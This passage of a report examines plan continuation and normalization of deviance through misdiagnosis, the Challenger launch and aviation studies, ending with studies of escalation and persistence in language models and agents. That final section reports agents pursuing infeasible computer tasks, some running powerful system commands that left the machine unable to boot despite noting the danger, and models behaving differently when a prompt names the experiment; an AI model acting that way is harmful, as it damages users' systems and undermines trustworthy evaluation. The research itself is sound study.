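Doctors have proposed similar pauses for diagnosis, with even less evidence that they work. Mull and colleagues suggest a short "diagnostic time-out" in which a doctor asks what else the illness could be, whether anything doesn't fit, whether the patient has more than one problem and whether to slow down. They acknowledge that nobody has directly linked their techniques to fewer errors. Ely, Graber and Croskerry recommend checklists, either general ones to make the doctor reflect or specific lists of diseases too dangerous to miss.

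Either might have helped the woman with "heart failure", since her weight loss didn't fit that diagnosis and tuberculosis belongs on any list of possible causes of a long-lasting cough. But a doctor has to decide to use them, and a confident doctor has little reason to. In research that Mull and colleagues cite, physicians' confidence stayed high however difficult the case was.

Everyone in an operating theatre can count failed intubation attempts, but there is no comparable sign that a diagnosis is failing unless somebody writes down when to reconsider it. The night resident could have added "reconsider if no better after two days of diuretic, or if the heart scan is normal" to the problem list. The team would then have had to reconsider by the third day, and someone might have looked for the missing scan.

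## Challenger and the normalization of deviance

A written condition for reconsidering a plan only works if people don't change it. NASA began the space shuttle programme expecting that hot gas would never touch the rubber seals in the booster rockets. By January 1986 its engineers had accepted damage to those seals on flight after flight. On the freezing morning of the 28th, a seal failed and the shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

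In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) calls the gradual part of this story the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept departures from its own standard as normal. The Challenger launch also involved plan continuation, which is easy to confuse with normalization of deviance, though each can occur without the other. A group can loosen its standard over years without anyone pressing on in the moment, and a crew can continue with a plan that violates a standard that hasn't changed.

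### Damage that became expected

Each booster was a stack of steel cases, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup. According to the Presidential Commission that investigated the accident in 1986, neither NASA nor the contractor, Morton Thiokol, had expected hot gas to reach the rings. But in a 1977 test the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed, which could leave the backup ring with nothing to press against.

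Vaughan found that NASA repeatedly went through the same sequence. Engineers found damage after a flight and treated it as a sign of danger. They then analysed it and redefined it as an acceptable risk. When the next flight came back safely, that decision became a precedent.

| Date | What engineers found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inch into a ring on the second flight | The top-level review for the next flight did not hear of it |
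| 1982–83 | The backup ring might not seal once the joint opened | NASA listed the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived its rule requiring one |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints on one flight | NASA accepted that later flights might have some erosion |
| January 1985 | Soot had passed several rings on the coldest launch so far | The next review referred back to the 1984 analysis |
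| April 1985 | Erosion of a backup ring | NASA put a formal constraint on later launches, and the booster manager waived it six times in a row |

The standard for acceptable erosion changed most in 1984. Thiokol calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inch of a ring, and a ring with simulated erosion of 0.095 inch had held in a laboratory test. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, therefore recorded that erosion did not constrain future launches. Any erosion had been a surprise in 1981, but after March 1984 a loss of 0.08 inch would have fallen within the expected range.

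Once engineers expected the damage, they also stopped reporting it as a problem. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, testified that each project had to log its flight anomalies and formally close them. The booster project did not classify erosion as an anomaly, so his office received no anomaly reports about it.

### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the launch site would fall far below freezing overnight. The Presidential Commission's account of that evening, based on testimony, has them presenting their concerns to Marshall's managers in a teleconference that began at 8:45 pm. Cold hardens an O-ring and makes it slower to seal, and Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared this to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The forecast for launch time was 26°F, and Robert Lund,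 Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended waiting to launch until the O-rings were at least 53°F, the temperature on the coldest earlier flight.

George Hardy of Marshall said that he was appalled by the recommendation but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. With a 53-degree limit, he said, NASA might not be able to launch until April. Others asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, but he could not.

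Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision, and Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching. When a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke.

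Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening he and his colleagues tried to prove that the motor would fail, and he didn't notice that the burden of proof had reversed. Nobody could have met that demand. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that even if they had claimed all the joints would fail, they would have been wrong, because five of them held.

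If losing a shuttle is 1,000 times as bad as delaying its launch, NASA should delay when the cold adds more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing it. Requiring proof that the shuttle would fail raises that threshold to a probability close to 1.

The engineers' evidence was also stronger than it looked. Somebody on the line pointed out that soot had passed the rings on a 75°F launch too, which made temperature seem unimportant. But that compared only flights with damage. The Commission's table of earlier flights allows a fuller comparison, for the joints between cases:

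| Joint temperature | Flights with recovered boosters | Flights with heat damage or soot |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F | 4 | 4 |
| 65°F or above | 19 | 3 |

The statistician Edward Tufte has argued that showing all the data would have led to a different decision, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. However, all four cold flights came after NASA had raised the air pressure it used to check the joints for leaks, which probably blew holes in the putty protecting the rings. Even among the 15 flights with the higher pressure, damage occurred on all four cold flights but only two of the eleven warmer ones. The numbers are small, and choosing the 65-degree cut-off after seeing the results makes the pattern look stronger, but the data would still have been ample reason to delay the launch.

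### Two processes in one meeting

The two processes differ on four points, and the teleconference has features of each.

| | Plan continuation | Normalization of deviance | The teleconference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time scale | Minutes or hours, within one task | Months or years, over many tasks | About two and a half hours, after years of earlier decisions |
| Has the standard moved? | No | Yes | The limit on erosion had; the joint had no temperature limit |
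| Do people know they are outside it? | Often, or they would if they checked | Mostly not, because they use the current standard | They knew no shuttle had flown so cold, but Marshall thought the launch was within the rules |
| What would interrupt it? | Someone with the power to stop, or a limit fixed beforehand | A comparison with the original standard, preferably by an outsider | Thiokol holding to its first recommendation, or a call to senior officials |

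The reversal looks like plan continuation. The plan was still to launch at 9:38 the next morning even though the weather had changed, and the people who wanted to stop had to justify stopping. Thiokol had also offered an alternative early in the evening, suggesting that NASA wait until noon or the afternoon.

But the managers' reasons for launching came from the earlier flights. They argued that a ring could lose three times as much material as in the worst previous case and still seal, which is reassuring only to people who already accept some loss. Even the engineers' limit of 53°F reflected this looser standard, because the flight at that temperature had the worst soot leakage, and under the original design the joint should not have flown at any temperature. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable flying in the conditions of earlier launches.

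Vaughan sees the teleconference as a repeat of the old pattern, with cold as one more anomaly to accept. That explains why Marshall's managers found the danger familiar. It explains less well why the contractor's managers reversed their company's recommendation against launching within half an hour, since managers and engineers had agreed in the earlier decisions she studied.

Different remedies might have worked at different times. The night before, Thiokol could have stopped the launch by repeating its advice, since Hardy had said he would not overrule it. In earlier years, someone needed to ask how much erosion the original design allowed, which was none. There was little opportunity to ask this in the top-level reviews. According to Vaughan, arguments about risk that lasted a day at the lowest level had been cut to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top.

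Mulloy telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 that night, but only about bad weather where ships were to recover the boosters. Mulloy considered the O-rings a matter to be handled at his own level, and thought Thiokol had resolved it. The launch director later said he would not have launched below 53°F had he known of the concern about the O-rings, but he said this knowing what had happened, so it is weak evidence of what he would have done.

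### What harmless violations teach

Berman and Dismukes argue in their Flight Safety Foundation article that pilots who repeatedly get away with breaking procedures adjust their sense of risk without realising it. Landing from an unstabilised approach is a current example. If a shortcut has a 1 in 200 chance of failing each time, a pilot has about a 78% chance (0.995^50) of using it 50 times without a failure.

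Fifty safe uses should therefore change an estimate of the failure rate very little. Someone who starts out thinking that rates of 1 in 200 and 1 in 2,000 are equally likely should still give the higher rate a 44% chance after fifty safe uses. Mulloy's 24 successful flights were even weaker evidence. If each flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, NASA would have had a 38% chance of completing all 24 without one, and none of them had tested the rings in such cold.

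Plan continuation and normalization reinforce each other through this record of success. When a crew presses on and lands safely, its colleagues learn of one more harmless violation. The next crew then treats the violation as normal and goes a little further. Suppose the looser version of the shortcut fails one time in 50. The chance of another 50 safe uses is only 36%, but whoever has the first accident can point to at least 50 earlier successes. Training that rewards AI agents for shortcuts could have a similar effect.

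Looser norms also leave less margin when conditions change. A crew that routinely stabilises its approach at 700 feet instead of 1,000 has less height left to notice an unusual tailwind. NASA had likewise used up much of its margin in ordinary conditions before the cold weather of the Challenger launch.

A safe return was poor evidence about the joint, but NASA had better evidence in the recovered rings, which engineers could inspect. They treated each damaged ring as evidence of how much damage a ring could survive, rather than as a partial failure.

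### Whether the managers knew

The Commission put more blame on the managers. It concluded that Thiokol reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. According to NASA's history of Marshall, *Power to Explore*, the Commission found that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported the Commission's concern that NASA was downgrading safety work while the pressure to launch more often grew. Feynman compared the flights to Russian roulette because each success encouraged another try.

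Vaughan at first believed that managers had knowingly broken rules to keep to the schedule. She changed her mind after comparing the alleged violations with NASA's procedures. The six waivers had followed the rules, which allowed signed exceptions after extra review. Assessments of other shuttle parts also used the phrase "acceptable risk", because NASA required engineers to judge any remaining risk. The engineers who opposed the launch had prepared the earlier assessments of the boosters. NASA also delayed launches often, including Challenger's three times, and the same booster engineers had once obtained a two-month delay.

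Her evidence is strong against the charge that managers secretly broke the rules, but weaker on whether they knew they were taking a risk, because a signed waiver shows that somebody knew of a problem. The delays don't settle the question either, since managers who postponed the launch for crosswinds on 27 January could still have been unwilling to postpone it for a danger that nobody could quantify.

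There is also some direct evidence of pressure. Aldrich and another official told investigators that NASA approved the 1983 waiver of the backup rule so that the next shuttle could fly, though the man who signed it denied this. Vaughan argues that such pressures shaped what both managers and engineers considered normal. A booster manager told her that he had spent far more time on parachutes, because a booster that sank cost money, whereas "we were just eroding O-rings". A manager can give in to that kind of pressure without deciding to risk a crew's lives.

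Vaughan seems to understate the early dissent. She faults the Commission for reporting that Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, had called the joint design unacceptable in 1977, when he had written that making "no change" to it was unacceptable. But the Commission's chapter on the joint's history quotes those words correctly. It also quotes a 1979 memo, written by Ray and signed by his branch chief, that called Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable". Ray later helped to modify the joint, and according to Vaughan both he and Boisjoly accepted the risk before the teleconference. The group's standard therefore loosened even though some members had once seen clearly that the joint fell short.

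After reading the manuscript, Boisjoly told Vaughan, "You make us sound like puppets." An explanation in which everybody conforms does not easily account for the two engineers who kept arguing after their colleagues had stopped.

Vaughan also criticises the Commission for letting hindsight guide its choice of witnesses. Of the fifteen working engineers who took part in the teleconference, the Commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch. But her own study also began with a known disaster. In 1996 she predicted that NASA's system would produce another accident, and in 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth. She attributes both losses to the same causes, but the shuttle was so risky that a prediction of another accident, with no date given, was likely to come true.

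More than 700 other shuttle parts had the same criticality rating as the booster joint, and engineers had accepted anomalies elsewhere without losing a shuttle. Researchers could compare the histories of those parts with that of the O-rings to see whether NASA also repeatedly accepted damage to many parts that never failed.

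## Whether plan continuation bias is a mechanism or a label applied after the accident

Research on pilots lacks the same kind of comparison. Investigators examine continued approaches that end in a crash but have little reason to examine those that end safely. Plan continuation bias might therefore be only a name that people give to ordinary flying after it ends badly, rather than a cause of accidents.

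Suppose crews meet doubtful weather 100,000 times. They continue 90,000 times, with nine accidents, and divert 10,000 times, with one. Continuing is then as safe as diverting, at one accident in 10,000, yet 90% of the accident reports describe a crew that continued. The airline accident counts, in which continuation appears in roughly half the cases, can't rule out that continuing was as safe as diverting.

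People reading the evidence from a crash are also prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable, or a decision as worse, because they know how it ended. Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, discusses the American Airlines flight that hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The investigators concluded that the crew had hurried. Their evidence included the captain's request to keep the speed up in the descent and, ten minutes later, a four-second exchange in which the pilots accepted a different runway. Dekker objects that each remark had its own context, and that investigators who search half an hour of flying for signs of hurry will find some. His criticism of the method is reasonable, but the first officer did say "we'll have to scramble to get down", so the investigators had some evidence of haste.

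Dekker also doubts that crews in this position decide to continue. Investigators working backwards from a crash see a point where the crew made the wrong choice, but the crew may have simply carried on with what they were doing, unaware that there was a choice to make.

Explanations that cite the bias can also be circular. If an investigator infers the bias from the fact that a pilot continued, the bias can't also explain why he continued. The NTSB came close to reasoning this way when it inferred the bias at Calabasas.

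Orasanu and Martin drew four possible causes of continuation from accident reports: ambiguous cues, underestimated risk, conflicting goals and a failure to think through the consequences. But they acknowledged that the question of whether anyone could identify such errors without a bad outcome "remains unanswered". They suggested looking for the same cues in the incident reports that pilots file with NASA. That would add flights that landed safely, but pilots rarely report an approach on which nothing went wrong.

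### What Dekker means by plan continuation

Dekker himself uses the term "plan continuation", without "bias". In *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations*, a handbook from the same year, he defines it as carrying on with the original plan despite cues that "together, in hindsight, warranted changing the plan". He calls this highly typical and explains it by the order in which evidence arrives. Early signs that a plan is safe are strong and clear, while later signs of change are often weak or contradictory.

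A crew could weigh such evidence perfectly and still continue for some time. If the forecast implies ten-to-one odds of a safe landing, and each later bad sign halves them, the odds stay better than even until the fourth bad sign. With a crash at stake, the crew should turn back long before then, but a crew that continues may have read the evidence correctly and accepted too much risk.

Dekker rejects the older label "confirmation bias" because he sees little evidence that people in changing situations look only for confirmation, and he thinks they almost always have an alternative in mind. The Little Rock crew never discussed diverting, which doesn't fit that last claim well.

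Later editions of the handbook differ in how they classify plan continuation. The chapter *So What Went Wrong?* lists it among "typical mechanisms" that get people into trouble. In the next edition the chapter, renamed *Explaining the Patterns of Breakdown*, advises investigators not to use "complacency" or "loss of situation awareness" as explanations. Dekker objects that "loss of situation awareness" only means people didn't know what the investigator knows now. His own definition of plan continuation, which rests on what the cues warranted in hindsight, has the same weakness unless the investigator also explains how the cues looked at the time.

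He therefore asks investigators to reconstruct the situation as the crew saw it. They first describe the events in the language pilots use for their own work and divide them into episodes. For each episode, they establish what information the crew had, what the crew were trying to do and where their attention was. They introduce psychological terms only after that, and tie each one to particular evidence. This method guards well against selecting convenient fragments. But investigators can't use it to tell whether a bias affected a decision, because a biased decision also makes sense to the person making it. For example, Staw's students presumably thought $13 million was a sensible amount to give a declining division.

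### Thunderstorms over Dallas

Finding out how often crews continue without an accident requires records of ordinary flights. Rhoda and Pawlak (1999), in *An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft*, matched the tracks of aircraft arriving at Dallas's two main airports with weather radar from nine stormy days in 1997. In 63 hours, 1,279 aircraft met storm cells 1,952 times. They flew through the cell 1,310 times and around it 642 times.

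The figures for heavy weather, meaning level 3 or above on a six-level scale of rain intensity, depended strongly on distance from the airport.

| Distance from the airport | Encounters with heavy weather | Flown through |
|---|---|---|
| Within 25 km | 297 | 266 (90%) |
| Farther than 25 km | 611 | 157 (26%) |

Rhoda and Pawlak studied routes rather than accidents, but nearly all of these flights must have landed safely. Dismukes (2007) gives a worldwide rate of about one accident with deaths or a destroyed aircraft per 1.14 million departures. Even if flying through a heavy cell made an accident a thousand times as likely, we would expect only about 0.2 accidents in 266 encounters. Flying through a storm near the runway therefore does little to distinguish crews who crash from crews who land safely.

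However, a safe landing doesn't prove that the decision to continue was safe, as Dekker warns in *Why we need new accident models*. If all 266 encounters ended safely, the risk of a crash in each could still be as high as about 1.1%, using the standard 95% upper limit of three divided by the number of trials. A crew who think a crash is 100,000 times as bad as a diversion should continue only if the risk is below 1 in 100,000. Establishing that would take about 300,000 safe encounters.

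The jump from 26% to 90% doesn't prove a bias either. Rhoda and Pawlak say that nobody can explain it without talking to the pilots. Crews near the airport are busier, their radar picks up more clutter from the ground, and they have less room to turn aside without losing their place in the landing sequence. Those who do avoid a storm there fly much longer routes on average. Since turning aside has greater drawbacks close to the runway, crews following the forward-looking rule would also continue more often there.

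Crews flew through heavy weather 56% of the time if another aircraft had used the same route in the previous ten minutes, and 26% of the time otherwise. When one aircraft gets through, that is evidence about the storm for the next crew.

Lateness is more suggestive, because being late doesn't make a storm safer. More than 25 km from the airport, aircraft that had flown at least 15 minutes longer than scheduled went through 14 of 36 heavy cells (39%), while the others went through 31 of 175 (18%). The wish to arrive could explain the difference, but the late crews may also have had fewer good alternatives, because they had burned more fuel and storms may have caused their delay.

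### The same reasoning with a different ending

In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) directly tested how much the outcome of a medical case affects the search for bias. They asked 37 physicians to read eight accounts of how a doctor had worked up a case and to choose the biases they saw from a list. According to a summary of the study, the physicians belonged to the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine. Half the cases had an ending that implied the diagnosis was right, and the other half had one that implied it was wrong.

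The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They also hardly agreed on which biases were present. This disagreement is arguably a bigger problem for the labels than the effect of how the case ended, because it suggests that a reviewer's list of biases depends more on the reviewer than on the case.

*A Resident Morbidity and Mortality Conference Curriculum* describes a course that taught trainee doctors to look for biases in cases they presented at a review meeting. All 24 presenters found some, with an average of 3.7 per case. The organisers counted this as a success, but a method that finds bias in every case can't show that bias changed the outcome of any of them.

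Aviation researchers could run a similar experiment. They could give accident investigators the record of an approach down to 500 feet, tell half of them that the aircraft landed safely and the other half that it ran off the runway, and ask both groups whether the crew showed plan continuation bias.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on hindsight

The objection applies most strongly to accident files, and much of the evidence in this report comes from elsewhere. Wiegmann and Goh fixed the simulator weather before anyone flew, and the investment and framing experiments varied one factor while the facts stayed the same. Staal, Alsma and colleagues deliberately created a bias by first giving 117 trainee doctors cases intended to bring certain diseases to mind, then asking them to diagnose similar-looking cases with a different cause.

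Some accident evidence also holds up against the objection that the label is applied in hindsight. Southwest had set its limits for approaches before the Burbank flight. Dekker replies that investigators can nearly always find a mismatch between rules and behaviour, even on uneventful flights. That is a good reason to find out how often crews break a rule without an accident, but the Burbank approach would have been outside the limits even if the plane had landed safely.

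Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, question how far biases found in experiments on students doing artificial tasks explain disasters. An experiment can show that a factor can make people continue, but investigators still need evidence that it affected a particular crew.

### A test for a genuine bias

Replacing a label with a cause requires measurement. In 1796 the astronomer Maskelyne dismissed his assistant Kinnebrook because Kinnebrook's observations didn't match his own. *Perspectives on Human Error*, by Woods and Cook, recounts how the astronomer Bessel studied the case and found systematic factors behind the discrepancy.

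Calling plan continuation a bias requires evidence that people continue more often than the odds justify, and that a specific factor changes how often they continue when the odds stay the same.

*Clarifying the muddle*, a paper on cognitive biases in medicine, describes them as systematic deviations from optimal reasoning. The word "systematic" matters because random mistakes cause accidents too. Suppose the minimum visibility is three miles, and pilots are equally likely to overestimate or underestimate visibility by one mile. When visibility is 2.5 miles, half of them estimate 3.5 and continue. When it is 3.5 miles, half estimate 2.5 and turn back unnecessarily. Every pilot who crashes after continuing below the minimum will have overestimated the visibility, even though pilots as a group have no tendency to do so. A fair test for bias therefore has to count unnecessary diversions as well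 as mistaken decisions to continue.

Researchers can identify a cause by varying one factor. *Decision making biases in the allied health professions* describes the usual method, in which two groups see versions of a case that differ in one respect, and a difference in their decisions reflects a bias. But the difference doesn't show which group was wrong. The group that continued more often may have judged the case correctly, so the decisions still need to be compared with the odds.

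The main explanations for continuing do unevenly on this test.

| Proposed cause | Do people continue more than the odds justify? | Does it change the rate while the odds stay fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading gradual changes in weather | Many simulator pilots broke the legal minimum, but errors in judging weather ran both ways in a later study | Not shown; the simulator study did not vary how fast the weather changed |
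| Distance flown or money spent | Unclear | Mixed in flying; no effect in the radar-aircraft experiment |
| Nearness to the goal | Unclear | It changes the rate, but usually the remaining cost as well |
| Seeing diversion as a loss | Unclear | Yes when experimenters worded the choice; no when pilots framed it themselves |
| A reward for arriving | Not shown; visibility stayed at or above the minimum | Only when the weather worsened early |
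| Responsibility for the first decision | Yes, in the failed-product cases | Probably, since new decision-makers stopped more often |
| Overload or deference to a captain | Yes, judged by written limits | Not shown; the evidence comes mainly from accidents |

Responsibility for the first decision comes closest to qualifying as a mechanism, because continuing was clearly a mistake in the experiment by Boulding and colleagues, and new decision-makers made it less often. But they may have stopped because they had no favourable first impression of the product, rather than because they had no earlier choice to defend. The experiment also tested executives who had a written case and time to think, conditions very different from those of a crew two minutes from a runway.

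No proposed cause clearly passes both parts of the test in flying. Distance flown comes closest, but its effect appeared in O'Hare's coastal flights and not on his mountain route.

Plan continuation bias is therefore best treated as a name for a pattern that probably has several causes. Hindsight alone doesn't explain the pattern, because pilots in simulators continued below minimums that experimenters had set in advance, although crashing a simulator does pilots no harm. A single mechanism is unlikely, because pilots who had flown further turned back sooner in one study and were more likely to continue in another. Different causes would also need different remedies. A fresh forecast could correct an outdated expectation, but it wouldn't remove the incentive created by a bonus for arriving.

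An investigator can fairly describe what a pilot did as "plan continuation", but needs separate evidence to call it a "bias". In the Calabasas accident, the NTSB found that the pilot had probably put pressure on himself to please a client, which is pressure that a helicopter company can try to reduce. Listing plan continuation bias as another contributing factor gives the company little information beyond the fact that he kept flying.

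## Tests of escalation in language models and agents

Researchers can give a language model the same decision thousands of times and change one sentence between runs, whereas the Calabasas investigators could not rerun the flight with a different client on board. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes a simple test of this kind. Each prompt describes a past decision that turned out badly and attributes it either to the model or to somebody else. The model then states how strongly it intends to change the decision.

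### Staw's task with a language model

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave Staw's full task to o4-mini, an OpenAI model, as part of 6,500 trials in four studies. In the first 2,000 trials, the model either chose the division that got the first $10 million or inherited a predecessor's choice, then split another $20 million. The division that had received the first investment got these average amounts:

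| | Division had recovered | Division had declined |
|---|---|---|
| Model had chosen it | $14.41 million | $4.65 million |
| Predecessor had chosen it | $14.19 million | $5.18 million |

Staw's students gave the most, about $13 million, to a declining division they had picked themselves. o4-mini gave such a division the least.

Staw's task doesn't establish which division deserves the money, so the result can't be shown to be "rational divestment", as Barkett and colleagues call it. Responsibility did not raise spending after bad news, but it may not have lowered it either. Only the responsible model was told that senior management was watching and that its job depended on sound judgment, which could explain why it spent half a million dollars less.

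The model may also have recognised the experiment, since the prompts kept Staw's two divisions and sums of money, and his study is famous enough to appear often in training text.

### Pairs of models, and a manager with a personal stake

In another 2,000 trials, o4-mini advised a vice president who had made the first investment. The model never agreed in the 500 trials where the vice president wanted to put more money into a declining division.

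The result was very different when two models exchanged three rounds of messages about a failing investment. Pairs of peers escalated their commitment in 249 of 251 runs (99.2%), while pairs in which one model was the vice president and the other only advised did so in 115 of 249 (46.2%).

Barkett and colleagues don't state what counted as escalation in the paired runs, so it is unclear what these rates measure. Working alone, the responsible model never gave the declining division more than $8 million of the $20 million. If escalation means giving it more than half, the model never escalated alone, and discussion had a very large effect. But the reported allocations are inconsistent. The average share going to consumer products is reported as 0.462 under a hierarchy and 0.992 among peers, the same digits as the escalation rates. Those two shares would average 0.728 over all the runs, but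 the reported average is 0.487. Consumer products was also only one of the two divisions that could have received the first investment.

The experiment had no condition in which a single model deliberated for three rounds, so longer deliberation could have caused the change without any influence from a partner. The 99.2% figure is therefore weak evidence that peers make each other escalate, though it is a good reason to repeat the experiment.

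In the last study, o4-mini played a finance executive who had championed a now-failing division for more than two decades. The executive held stock options tied to the division, feared for his job, was going through a divorce and had a child's tuition to pay. When asked to divide $50 million, the model gave the division 68.95% on average.

Barkett and colleagues compared this result with an even split and did not test the model without the persona. They therefore can't tell which part of the biography mattered, or whether the model would have given that division more than half anyway. The model was playing a desperate man and may simply have written what such a man would do. The stock options also gave the executive a financial reason to support the division, just as LILCO had a financial reason to finish Shoreham.

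The 2,000 runs are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. The reported quartiles imply that at least half of them gave one of two figures, 64.61% or 83.60%. Repeating a prompt shows how one model answers that prompt, which is much less informative than asking 2,000 people. A better experiment would keep the biography and remove one pressure at a time, starting with the options.

### Disguising the experiment

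Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tried to separate a model's bias from its knowledge of the experiment. Some prompts named the psychological effect under study, while others presented the same task as routine work. Bose used a textbook scenario and an invented one with the same structure, which the model was less likely to have met in training. Bose ran each combination with an agreeable persona, a disagreeable persona and no persona, making 12 conditions. The model was gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

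In each condition, Bose compared how often the model continued a project with and without a sentence about earlier investment. The difference was zero in nine conditions and less than two percentage points in the other three. Bose puts the human effect at about 35 points.

These precautions made a large difference in another of Bose's experiments, based on Solomon Asch's work on conformity. The model had to judge the length of a line after several others had given the same wrong answer. In the textbook version with no persona, gpt-oss-120B went along with the group in 83.3% of trials when the prompt named the experiment and in none when it didn't. Running only the named version would have made the model look strongly conformist. Naming the sunk-cost experiment had no such effect.

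The sunk-cost test was easy, however, because the prompts stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. If a model nearly always stops under those conditions, the experiment can't show whether past spending would change a close decision. Researchers could adjust the project's prospects until the model continues about half the time, then add the sentence about past spending. Bose used only one textbook scenario and one invented one, though he cites a test of eight models that also found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects.

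### A history of failed steps

A questionnaire states the past investment in a sentence, alongside the other relevant facts. An agent usually reads a growing record of its earlier actions and their results before choosing each new action. After fifty steps on a failing approach, most of that record concerns the approach, and it may contain nothing about an alternative. The agent also has to work out that the approach has failed, whereas Bose's prompts stated this. A model that stops sensibly in a questionnaire could therefore persist during a long agent run.

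*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) provides some evidence of persistence in language models, using a game that psychologists designed to study why people stick with goals they should drop. GPT-5 persisted more than people did and, as a result, filled fewer of the nets that players were trying to fill. Qwen3 32B, a smaller model from Alibaba, persisted about as much as people did.

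Neither result shows that past investment was the cause. At least four causes could make an agent carry on, and a different change would help with each.

| Possible cause | Change that should reduce persistence |
|---|---|
| Past investment | Less work already done, with the same amount left to do |
| Failure to notice | A plain statement that the approach has failed |
| Instruction-following | Permission from the user to stop |
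| Reward for completion | Training that gives as much credit for stopping correctly as for finishing |

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, came closest to testing the first cause. Their agents searched small collections of fictional documents for an answer they could reach only by following a trail of four documents. Before each agent began, Xiao and Yu added ten fabricated search steps to its history, all on a trail that did not lead to the answer. In comparison runs, the ten steps were of similar length but went through unrelated documents. The agent then had 12 tool calls left. Xiao and Yu counted it as switching if at least one search returned mostly documents from a productive trail.

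In a separate, exploratory version, the researchers rigged the results of the agent's first five searches to favour the dead end, without fabricating anything, and then let later searches work normally.

| Model | Switched after unrelated steps | Switched after dead-end steps | Rigged version: reached a normal search | Of those, switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 87% | 23.5% | 12.5% | 96% |
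| GLM-5 | 100% | 83% | 24% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85% | 99.5% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92% | 62.5% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 21.5% | 79% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93% | 39% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95% | 58.5% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96% | 58.5% | 81% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 83% | 99% |

Eight of the nine models switched less after the dead-end steps. The length of the history can't explain this, because the comparison history was just as long. For most models the effect was modest, but Qwen3-Next usually stayed on the dead end.

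Past investment is still a doubtful explanation. In another comparison, Xiao and Yu described identical work as either the agent's own or a previous assistant's, and detected no difference in switching. This result counts against self-justification, although Olivola found that people also respond to money someone else has spent. Qwen3-Next's switching also fell sharply after only two dead-end steps, when the agent had little to lose by changing direction.

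Both histories contained names to search for, but only the dead-end history also gave the agent a lead that seemed connected to the question. An agent that doesn't know a lead is false may reasonably follow it for a few more searches. To isolate the effect of past work, Xiao and Yu would need two histories that end with the same lead, one reached in two steps and the other in ten.

In the rigged version, where the agents did the work themselves, most models switched once they reached a normal search, but many runs ended before then. Only 25 of Qwen3-Next's 200 runs reached one, so its 96% switching rate comes from a small and unusual group of runs. Some agents may have used up their calls opening documents, and others presumably answered too soon.

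### Tasks that cannot succeed

If an agent's goal is impossible from the start, the forward-looking rule is to stop at once. An agent that begins anyway has no past investment to explain its choice. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 90 computer tasks that an agent should question or refuse. A third of the tasks had contradictory or infeasible goals, such as creating a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a 54-gigabyte disk.

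An agent had up to 15 steps on a virtual computer. Another model then judged whether the agent had shown "blind goal-directedness", which means pursuing a goal regardless of feasibility, safety or context. The judge agreed with human reviewers in 93.75% of sampled cases.

The average rate was 80.8% over all the tasks and 87.4% on the contradictory or infeasible ones, where GPT-5 reached 96.6% and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate, 70%. Agents fully carried out what they intended in only 28.9% of these tasks, largely because many were impossible. Agents sometimes persisted after a failure. When the ordinary disk tool failed to create the huge partition, some tried powerful system commands, which sometimes left the virtual computer unable to start.

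These rates don't show how often agents behave this way in ordinary use, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks in trial runs until the tasks reliably produced the behaviour. They also tested older models than Xiao and Yu did.

Some agents continued because they had not noticed the problem. One opened an image and activated the crop tool before it recognised that the requested dimensions were negative. But Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that the 20,000-gigabyte partition was unsafe and unrealistic, then went ahead, giving the user's request as its reason. Shayegani and colleagues call this "request-primacy". The stated reason is fairly direct evidence that the model was following instructions, although it may not be what produced the action.

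Asking the agents to pause and reflect before each step reduced the overall rate from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1 and from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4. Nearly all the tasks called for caution, so these results can't show whether the same prompt would make agents abandon ordinary tasks.

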